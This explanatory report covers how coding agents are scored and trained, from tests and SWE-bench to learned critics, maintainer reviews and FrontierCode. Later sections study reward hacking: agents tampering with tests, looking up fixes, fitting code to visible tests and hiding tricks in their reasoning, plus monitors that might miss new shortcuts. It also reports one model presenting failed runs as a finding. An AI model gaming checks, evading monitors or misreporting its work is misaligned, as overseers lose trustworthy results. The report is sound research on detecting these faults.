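# Learned critics for coding agents trained on real-world outcomes

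## How coding agents are scored and rewarded

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to complete a software task. Developers need to score each piece of work, both to compare agents and to train them. They have mostly used automated tests, which are small programs that run the changed code and report pass or fail. Users also care about outcomes such as whether a colleague accepts the change, whether the code stays in the project and whether the agent saved them effort. A learned critic is a model that reads the record of an agent's work and predicts such outcomes. These outcomes are few and come late, and it is still unclear whether a critic trained on them can give a better signal than tests do.

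### From request to merge

A developer might ask an agent to fix a calendar library that rejects 29 February. The agent searches the repository (the project's code and its history), opens the file that parses dates, edits it, runs the tests, reads an error message, corrects the edit and signals that it has finished. The full record of the user's messages, the agent's actions and the tools' outputs is called a trajectory. If the developer then asks for support for two-digit years, the agent starts a new round of work. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides trajectories into segments, each running from a user request to the agent's signal that it has finished.

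The earliest scores come from a project's tests, which usually take seconds or minutes, and from critics, which can be as quick. In a test on ten segments, Wang and colleagues' critic took about 1.1 seconds per segment, compared with 17 for a general reasoning model filling in the same rubric, a written list of behaviours to judge one by one.

The next step is a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the project's main code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports a median wait of 1.2 minutes for a first AI review when the author and reviewer are different products, and 4.7 minutes when they are the same product. Somebody then either merges the pull request, accepting it into the main code, or closes it without merging.

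The time a pull request takes to merge varies widely. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, examined pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to July 2025. Of those that were merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes, while those that drew a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Differences between repositories explained about two-fifths of the variation in waiting time, even after Russo accounted for the agent and the change. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports longer waits in vLLM, a large open-source project for running language models. In the most recent period, the median wait there was about a day, and 10% of merged pull requests took more than 16.8 days. Those figures cover human and agent work together.

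A merge after six minutes provides a label quickly, but it may only mean that nobody reviewed the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a sample of public projects, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026. A merge from 2026 therefore probably reflects more human judgement than one from 2025.

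The slowest signals take months. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed about 649,000 lines from merged pull requests, some by agents and some by people, for at least five months each. Among the lines that somebody later changed, the median time to the change was about 40 days. They treat such a change as neutral, since developers also rewrite sound code to add features. Wang and colleagues use "code survival" for a different measurement, the share of a segment's added or changed lines that remain in the final merged change. It is available earlier, at the merge.

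Merges and surviving lines are outcome proxies, recorded events that stand in for real usefulness.

### How a past fix becomes a test-scored task

Suppose a maintainer fixed the leap-day bug years ago. The project's history then contains everything needed for a task scored by tests: the bug report (an "issue" on GitHub), the code before the fix, the fix, and the tests the maintainer added with it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used such histories to create *SWE-bench*, the benchmark that most later work builds on.

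SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks drawn from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. The first filter kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and touched test files, which left 11,407 candidates. Each pull request was split into a test patch and a "gold" patch that holds the fix (a patch is a file listing lines to add and remove). The tests were then run twice on the old code, once with only the test patch and once with both patches. A candidate stayed in only if at least one test went from failing to passing. A final filter removed tasks that would not install and tasks whose tests called functions introduced by the fix, because an agent could hardly guess the names.

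The agent gets the issue text and the old code but never sees the tests. When it has finished, a script applies the test patch and the agent's patch, then runs the tests. The attempt counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test now passes and every pass-to-pass test, which already passed before the fix, still does. In the median task, the gold patch changes about 15 lines, and there are 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so often a single test checks whether the bug is gone.

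That one test can also be too strict. Suppose the leap-day test expects a particular error message for 30 February, but the issue never mentions the message. A good fix with different wording would fail. OpenAI warned its annotators about this kind of mismatch when it had software engineers screen the benchmark. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports that the engineers removed tasks with underspecified issues or overly restrictive tests. The result was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. Newer variants cover more programming languages, and one of them, SWE-bench Pro, has longer and harder tasks, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026).

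### Training on pass or fail

The same setup can train an agent. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule for choosing the next action. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reduces the update to two factors, the direction of change that makes an action more likely and a number for how good the result was. The action becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. A score from a fixed automatic check, such as a test run, is called a verifiable reward.

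Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, give a clear worked case. Their agent makes ten attempts at each problem. An attempt earns 1 if its final patch passes the tests and 0 if not, minus a penalty for running past a set number of steps. The training program then compares each attempt with its own group:

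advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If three of the ten attempts pass and none runs too long, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.5 and each failing one about −0.65. If all ten pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero, and the program drops the group because the model can't learn from it. Every step of an attempt receives the same advantage, so training reinforces an unnecessary step in a passing attempt as strongly as the step that fixed the bug.

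Unreliable tests would corrupt these numbers, so Golubev and colleagues ran tests 50 times and discarded tasks whose results varied. This and other filters cut 21,336 tasks to 7,249. They first fine-tuned an open 72-billion-parameter model on 6,548 of its own passing trajectories, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 11% to about 20%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. Those scores are far below what current agents reach, but the gain shows that a model can learn a lot from pass-or-fail results alone.

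### Why tests became the default

One reason to score coding agents with tests is the low cost. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that built 269 valid tasks from 671 issues at an average of $0.045 each. Another reason is that, once flaky tests are removed, a test run gives the same result every time, and a program can read that result. *SWE-Factory* reports that a manual check of 2,085 test logs agreed with the automatic grading in every case. The check covered whether the tests had passed, which is much easier to establish than whether the code was good. Low cost and automatic grading allow training on a very large scale. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the makers of Qwen3-Coder ran 20,000 environments in parallel, and that the agent DeepSWE learned with verified task completion as its only reward.

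Tests are also harder to manipulate than a learned judge. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave this reason for preferring rule-based checks, including test cases for programming problems, in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had led to reward hacking in large training runs. In reward hacking, the policy earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The company added that retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process.

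Tests are only relatively resistant to exploitation, since an agent can sometimes tamper with them or look up the original fix. Passing them also doesn't mean that a maintainer would accept the code. Alibaba's Qwen Team, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), judges a training signal by three properties: whether it can be produced at scale, how much of the user's intent it reflects, and whether it holds up while a policy trains against it. By its account, tests are easy to produce at scale and hold up fairly well during training, but "cover only a thin layer of intent". Language-model judges reflect more of the intent but are easier to exploit. Expert reviewers' judgments reflect intent well and hold up during training, but there are too few reviewers.

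### What a critic learns from

A critic takes in a trajectory or a code change and returns a number for how good it is. When developers use that number to train a policy, the critic is also a reward model. (Older reinforcement learning uses "critic" for something else, a network inside the training algorithm that estimates future reward at each step. When Golubev and colleagues write of doing without a critic, that is the one they mean.)

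Several groups have trained critics on test results. A critic needs labels from real use if it is to predict more than whether code passes its tests, and Wang and colleagues call that feedback sparse, delayed and noisy.

Outcome labels are sparse, meaning that most work never gets one. Of the 151,837 segments in the records of real use, about 4% have a code-survival label and 6% have a merge label.

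A delayed label arrives long after the work. The slowest tenth of vLLM pull requests take more than two weeks to be merged. The usual reinforcement learning methods update a policy on attempts it has just made, so a label that arrives this late would describe an outdated version of the policy.

A noisy label does not always reflect what it is meant to measure. For example, a maintainer may revert a change because the code was faulty or because the team redesigned that part of the program. For this reason, *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not use reverts as a main outcome.

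### Reading an AUC and a Best@K figure

AUC is the chance that a critic scores a random success above a random failure. For example, a critic might give two successful segments 0.9 and 0.4, and three failed ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure. The 0.9 is higher than all three failures' scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the critic orders five of the six pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect critic would have an AUC of 1.0. The best AUC that Wang and colleagues report for predicting code survival is 0.69, which means about 69 of every 100 pairs are in the right order. Because AUC depends only on order, dividing all five scores in the example by ten would leave it at 0.83, even though the top success would then score only 0.09.

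Best@K is the success rate when a critic picks one of K attempts at each task. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of three tasks, and one attempt succeeds on the first task, two on the second and three on the third. Picking at random would succeed half the time on average. If the critic picks a successful attempt on two of the tasks, its Best@4 is 67%. The highest possible score here is 100%, because every task has at least one successful attempt, but in practice the ceiling is lower. The agent that Golubev and colleagues trained solved 39.0% of tasks on an average single attempt, and 58.4% of tasks had at least one success among ten attempts. A critic choosing among those ten attempts could therefore raise the success rate from 39.0% to at most 58.4%.

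A critic's choice among attempts at a task makes no difference if they all succeed or all fail, so Wang and colleagues leave such tasks out. On the 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks with mixed results, their critic reached a Best@8 of 73.8%, against 57.9% for random picking. The gain is 15.9 points on those tasks, but about 4.7 points over all 500.

### Three uses, and very different pressure

The least risky way to use a critic is to have it choose among an agent's finished attempts. This doesn't change the agent, so the worst the critic can do is pick a bad attempt that the agent would have produced anyway. But the more attempts there are, the more likely it is that a bad one gets a far higher score than it deserves. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, found that critics trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could make worse picks as the number of attempts grew. This is a small case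 of overoptimisation, which means selecting or training so hard on a proxy for quality that true quality stops improving or declines.

A critic can also select training examples. Golubev and colleagues kept the trajectories that passed the tests. Where no tests exist, a critic could rank recorded segments and keep the best for fine-tuning. The critic's mistakes would then affect the policy, but only through a single round of filtering existing work.

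Serving as the reward in reinforcement learning is far more demanding for a critic. Over many rounds, the policy produces new attempts, the critic scores them, and the policy shifts towards whatever scored well. If long explanations or confident summaries raise the score, the policy will drift towards them and soon produce work unlike anything in the critic's training data. The size of each score also matters, not only the order. Shum and colleagues call the match between scores and real success rates calibration, and their example of poor calibration is a critic that outputs 0.9 when the real chance of success is 60%.

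In a direct comparison, two critics were nearly equal as selectors, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as rewards, one supported steady improvement, but the other led the training run to collapse. The critic that failed had an AUC 0.095 lower and about three times the calibration error. The comparison covered only one pair of small, early critics, so it cannot establish which weakness caused the collapse. Both critics also learned from test results rather than deployment. Still, the comparison shows that a critic with a good Best@K score can be unsafe to use as a reward.

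## Expert review of code that passes its tests

A critic trained on real-world outcomes is worth building only if tests miss something that users care about. The most direct way to find out is to ask a project's maintainers whether they would merge changes that pass the tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published such a study in March 2026. It found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes, even after an adjustment for how often they reject human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted.

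### How METR ran the review

METR recruited four active maintainers by email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

METR reused changes that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had already generated by running five models on the benchmark. The oldest model dates from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Maintainers reviewed 296 of these changes, and the main comparison uses the 265 that had passed the tests. METR counted every change that failed the tests as a rejection. To check this assumption, maintainers reviewed 31 failing changes across 27 issues and found only one issue where valid work had failed the tests. This is weak evidence, because METR did not choose those changes at random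 and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave a main reason, and estimated how close the change was to being mergeable. They were not told whether a person or a model had written it, although the style may have revealed this in some cases. METR made allowances for the agents by deleting leftover debugging files before the review and asking maintainers not to hold missing tests against a change.

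In a similar but much smaller study in 2025, METR's own researchers, who were not maintainers of the projects, judged one model's work on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer sample, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

### The 68% human baseline

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with decisions their project made years ago. To measure this, METR included in the review queue 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 32 of them (about 68%).

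METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%, meaning that they accept its changes half as often as they accepted the human fixes. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests.

After this adjustment, the average acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the average test score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together the two gaps reveal the averages behind them. With T for the test score and M for the unadjusted acceptance rate:

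T − M = 34.9

T − (M ÷ 0.68) = 24.2

Solving these equations gives a T of about 57.6 and an M of about 22.7. So out of every 100 attempts, about 58 passed the tests, and maintainers would have merged about 23.

Reporting the adjusted gap to a decimal place overstates its precision. METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, which comes from only 47 reviews. A standard calculation for a sample of that size puts the true human acceptance rate between about 55% and 81%, so the adjusted gap would be between roughly 16 and 30 points.

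The baseline may also be somewhat unfair to the agents. The human fixes had already been through review, whereas the agents submitted first drafts. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes because they were already part of the project.

The gap remained when METR repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting a change as a success if a maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met that standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores, so maintainers' strictness about final details does not explain the gap.

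The gap varied a lot between projects, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn and 23.3 in Sphinx to 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the pytest figure could reflect either the project's high standards or the reviewer's own strictness.

METR also used the results to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the code. Both estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are short and similar in length.

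### Why maintainers said no

Maintainers could give three main reasons for a rejection: the change did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for example, it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions). The difference matters for training because better tests could catch the first two problems, but no test of the program's behaviour can detect that a working fix is hard to read or duplicates an existing function.

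The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 got changes accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected changes passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

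Five models are too few to establish whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

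### Would better prompting close the gap?

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise after reading the reviewer's comments, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers were also reviewing code for old issues without continuous integration, the automated checks that a project runs on every proposed change. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so the results may not hold for current models. METR thinks better prompting and setup would likely fix many of the quality problems.

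This is a reasonable reply where the project has a rule that someone can write down, such as one in a style guide, because the prompt can include it. Prompting is less promising for fixes that don't work, because the agent already had the issue text and still misunderstood the problem or missed part of it. Prompting also requires the user to know in advance what could go wrong. METR did not rerun the agents with better prompts, so its study can't show how much of the gap would remain.

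Even if prompting helped a lot, the training signal would still be flawed. A reward based only on tests gives the same score to all 58 passing attempts in the example above, including the 35 that maintainers would send back, so it does not train the policy to favor the other 23.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended after finding design flaws and contamination in SWE-bench Verified (models may have seen the tasks or their solutions during training).

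An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher then made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed.

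Many of the broken tasks had overly strict tests that required details the instructions never mentioned. Others had instructions that left out a requirement or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews, perhaps because a missing check is harder to notice than a wrong one.

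The leading models' score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of the 80.3%, so at least 10 points must come from broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of those passes. In others, models may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix.

### Two faults in a test reward

A test produces a false positive when it accepts faulty work and a false negative when it rejects correct work. On a benchmark, these errors can partly cancel out and leave the overall score about right, but they don't in training, because each attempt gets its own reward.

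Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at the leap-day bug and is trained with the group-based method that Golubev and colleagues used. Six attempts fix the bug, but the test requires a particular error message, and only two of the six happen to use it. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the two passing attempts get an advantage of +2 and the other eight get −0.5. Training makes all eight less likely, even though four of them fix the bug.

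Suppose the test checks 29 February 2024 but not 29 February 1900, which never existed because 1900 was not a leap year. Eight attempts pass, but three of them wrongly accept the 1900 date. The average reward is 0.8, so all eight get an advantage of +0.5, and training reinforces the three faulty fixes as much as the five correct ones. A policy can also learn to seek out gaps in the tests, which is a form of reward hacking.

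Adding tests catches more faulty work, but each new test may also reject good solutions by requiring a detail they could handle differently. Loosening the tests lets more good solutions pass, but also more bad ones.

### What FrontierCode grades

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to reduce both faults. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks built with maintainers from 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The benchmark is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge the resulting code.

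The maintainers write the grading criteria in advance and software applies them, whereas maintainers in METR's study read each submission. Hidden tests check that the change works and breaks nothing else, and the project's own commands check the build and the formatting. Another check limits which files the agent may touch and how much it may change. A language model then grades qualities such as readability and fit with the project's conventions.

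Two of the methods deal with problems that ordinary tests handle badly. If a correct solution uses a function name or error message that the tests don't expect, a language model adapts the tests before they run. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, because tests that pass there can't detect the bug.

Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them from merging the change. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Because a change can earn partial credit, a benchmark score of 45% does not mean that maintainers would merge 45% of the changes.

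Each task's author tested the criteria for weaknesses by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution and by writing a valid solution that differed from the reference. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

In one of their examples, the task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line but sent the rest directly to the error output. The program behaved correctly, so a test of its output would have passed. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker in the criteria, so the solution scored zero, though another maintainer might have merged it with a comment.

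FrontierCode's prompts include the project's guidelines for tests, formatting and style, which METR's agents did not get as instructions. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at launch in June 2026, still scored only 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Written guidelines did not fix every problem, although these tasks were much harder than those in METR's sample.

Scores rose quickly, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. It has 43% more blockers than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For instance, if a bug report mentions one faulty piece of code and a related piece has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions, and the last column below gives the difference in points.

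| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The table does not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The two leading models lost about 10 points on the harder version, which has stricter criteria, while the others lost 19 to 27. This widened the gaps between models that had scored similarly on version 1.1.

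Cognition has a stake in these results because SWE-2 is its own model, but SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth in the new version. Its score dropped 26 points, about as much as that of Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained it from. A larger concern is that the tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. In Epoch AI's catalogue of benchmarks, *FrontierCode 1.1* gives the verdict "Not enough info".

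Rankings may also depend on the kind of grading. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares several models on FrontierCode 1.1 and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. SWE-2 came first on Terminal-Bench with 92.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 89.9%, but GPT-6 Astra led by 3.3 points on FrontierCode. This is only weak evidence that tests and maintainers' criteria favour different models, because the tasks differ as well as the grading.

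The work on version 2.0 also raises doubts about merged code as a standard. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project had merged. Closer review often found subtle problems in the merged versions, and in one case an AI agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Similarly, METR found that maintainers accepted only 68% of fixes their projects had already merged. A merge is evidence of good work, but a critic trained on merges will also learn from some flawed changes.

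### Staff-graded work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI applied expert judgement to a wider range of work by testing models on tasks from its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round with six models and 11 tasks, which included building interactive data tools, designing graphics and planning research. Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would, its own workspace and one attempt without human help.

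*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

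Models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work, so the average probably understates their coding ability. The choice of tasks also lowers the average. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, even though those two lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

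### A judgement at one moment

Expert review can detect faults that tests miss, and it can do so before anyone uses the code. But it measures quality at one moment. The maintainers in METR's study did not merge any of the changes, so nobody learned whether the accepted ones would have caused bugs later or the rejected ones would have worked well enough.

Many of a reviewer's objections are predictions. In the FrontierCode example, the stricter solution brings little benefit unless someone later changes the warning function. An experienced maintainer may be good at predicting which shortcuts will cause trouble, but neither METR nor Cognition tracked the code afterward to check.

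METR's reviewers turned down 15 human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, which shows that a review can differ widely from an outcome. Finding out whether those fixes caused problems, or worked until someone replaced them, would require checking the projects' records of merges and later changes.

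## Controlled training runs with test-based rewards

Controlled training runs can show whether training on tests widens the gap between passing tests and being useful. Researchers train the same model twice, change one part of the setup and compare the results. The reviews in METR's study can't show this because the maintainers judged models that had already been trained. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team tried two repairs to a test-based reward. The first removed tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and the second penalised agents for taking shortcuts.

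### Filtering out mismatched tasks

The team built its training tasks from GitHub pull requests and, as in SWE-bench, ran each task's tests on both the old and the fixed code. This check shows that the tests detect some change, but not that they cover the instruction's requirements. Some instructions were only a few words long or relied on a private Slack discussion. Some tests checked a feature unrelated to the task or required output containing a typo.

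To find such tasks, the team used a language-model agent as a judge. The agent explored the repository, read the tests and ran commands, then decided whether the instruction was clear and whether the tests matched it. The team compared its decisions with human labels. The version that was best at identifying matching tests was given worked examples and the original fix, and used a majority vote of three runs.

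| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Is the instruction clear? | 100% | 83.1% |
| Do the tests match it? | 75.9% | 87.2% |

Precision is the share of the judge's "yes" answers that the human annotators agreed with, and recall is the share of the annotators' "yes" answers that the judge also gave. So about a quarter of the tasks that the judge approved on the second question still had mismatched tests.

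Although the filter was imperfect, an internal Qwen-Turbo model trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than one trained without the filter, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The team published the comparison as training curves and did not state the size of the gain. OpenAI also found broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, so scores on it are an imperfect measure.

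Part of the benefit may be saved computing time. Poor tasks were much more common among those that a Qwen model never solved. In group-based training, a model learns nothing from tasks it never solves, so the computing time used on them is wasted.

### Shortcuts on well-made tasks

Tests check only the final code, so an agent can pass by finding the original fix, altering the tests or writing code that works only for the tests it can see. The Qwen Team had removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it, but shortcuts were still common when the team reviewed training attempts. Overall, 60.0% of the attempts passed.

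Some shortcuts did not appear to help agents pass. Agents fitted their code to visible tests in 30.0% of attempts, but only 51.6% of those attempts passed. They tampered with the evaluation program in 8.3% of attempts, and 41.5% of those passed. They retrieved a copy of the solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those passed.

These are correlations. An agent may tamper only after honest attempts have failed, in which case the low pass rate reflects hard tasks and is weak evidence about whether tampering works. The 72.3% figure is more worrying, because training can make a rare but successful shortcut common.

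### Training with a monitor

The team's second fix was a behaviour monitor, which examines the whole trajectory as well as the final code. It checks the commands an agent ran, the files it opened and its network use against a list of suspicious patterns, and reduces the reward if any match. After each training period, a reviewing agent inspects new trajectories, especially those that passed or triggered the monitor, and the team adds recurring shortcuts to the list.

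*The Verification Horizon* compares training with and without this monitor on three benchmarks. A pass counts as a "shortcut" if it triggers the monitor and as "clean" otherwise. The last column is the ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the two. In each cell, the first figure is from training without the monitor and the second is from training with it.

| Benchmark | Clean passes (%) | Shortcut passes (%) | All passes (%) |
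|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 → 64.98 | 41.35 → 0.70 | 77.84 → 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 → 66.33 | 23.76 → 0.84 | 74.49 → 67.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 → 50.27 | 20.61 → 0.13 | 54.04 → 50.40 |
| Average | 40.22 → 60.53 | 28.57 → 0.56 | 68.79 → 61.09 |

With monitoring, clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53% on average, while shortcut passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. But the unmonitored model had a higher ordinary pass rate on all three benchmarks, by 7.7 points on average, because that rate counts a looked-up fix the same as one the agent worked out.

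The pass rate was also a misleading guide to when to stop training. In the unmonitored run, it could keep rising while a growing share of the successes relied on shortcuts, and the clean pass rate fell sharply late in the run.

### What "clean" measures

The monitor both shaped the training and classified which passes were clean, so the result is partly circular. If the monitor misses a type of shortcut, the agent keeps the full reward for using it, and the evaluation counts the pass as clean. Training could therefore replace shortcuts the monitor detects with ones it misses.

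Other groups that search trajectories for cheating warn that they may miss cases. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute treats the counts from its language-model monitor as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its review tool found, but says the tool may have missed others.

The Qwen Team's monitored model had a clean-pass rate of 60.53%, a gain of 20.31 points. To erase that gain, at least a third of the model's clean passes would have to be undetected shortcuts, and more if the monitor also missed some in the other run. The regular updates to the list make that less likely but can't rule it out.

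The clean pass rate rose because agents avoided the listed shortcuts more often, not because they became more skilled. Without the monitor, they avoided the shortcuts in about 62% of attempts, and about 65% of those attempts passed. With the monitor, they avoided them in about 99% of attempts, and about 61% of those passed.

However, the two groups of attempts may differ in difficulty. If the unmonitored agent used shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, its remaining attempts were on easier ones, and the 65% overstates its ability. It may also have been able to solve some of the other tasks without a shortcut. Running both models with every known shortcut blocked would give a better estimate of how they would handle a new bug, which has no existing fix to look up.

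### Checks kept out of training

One way to avoid the circularity is to audit a model with a check that plays no part in its reward. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard programming problems, using a test program that the submitted code could interfere with. They used a stricter program, which called the solution directly and checked its answers, only for auditing.

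For all four models, the pass rate under the weak program rose above the rate under the strict one, and known ways of interfering with the tests explained most of the difference. Prohibiting these tricks in the instructions delayed and reduced their use but did not eliminate it. Reading the models' reasoning was also an unreliable safeguard, because in two of the models the reasoning hid or disguised the trick in nearly every confirmed case.

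Hu and colleagues made hacking easy to learn. They told the models about the weak points beforehand, either in the instructions or through additional training documents, and honest solutions to these problems were rare. The experiment shows that training can amplify a known trick, but not how often that happens in ordinary training. The strict program also had a gap, which the two Qwen models sometimes exploited, mainly by writing the expected answers into their code.

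Another approach is to measure hacking on tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in coding environments that it could exploit, then measured hacking on new tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail these tests, so a pass is evidence of hacking. Earlier training meant to shape the model's character did not prevent hacking. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) lists ImpossibleBench and CATCH, a testbed for reward hacking in coding reinforcement learning, among environments whose designers know in advance what counts as a hack.

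Shortcuts also appear in training runs not designed to provoke them. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained 27-billion-parameter models on a mix of coding, command-line and office tasks. In one early run, agents used exposed copies of the solution in 12.33% of attempts at one type of coding task. Those attempts made up 42.84% of rewarded attempts, so the shortcut influenced training far out of proportion to its overall frequency. The researchers then removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files.

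### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with rates from a Ukrainian news report on it, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

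| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
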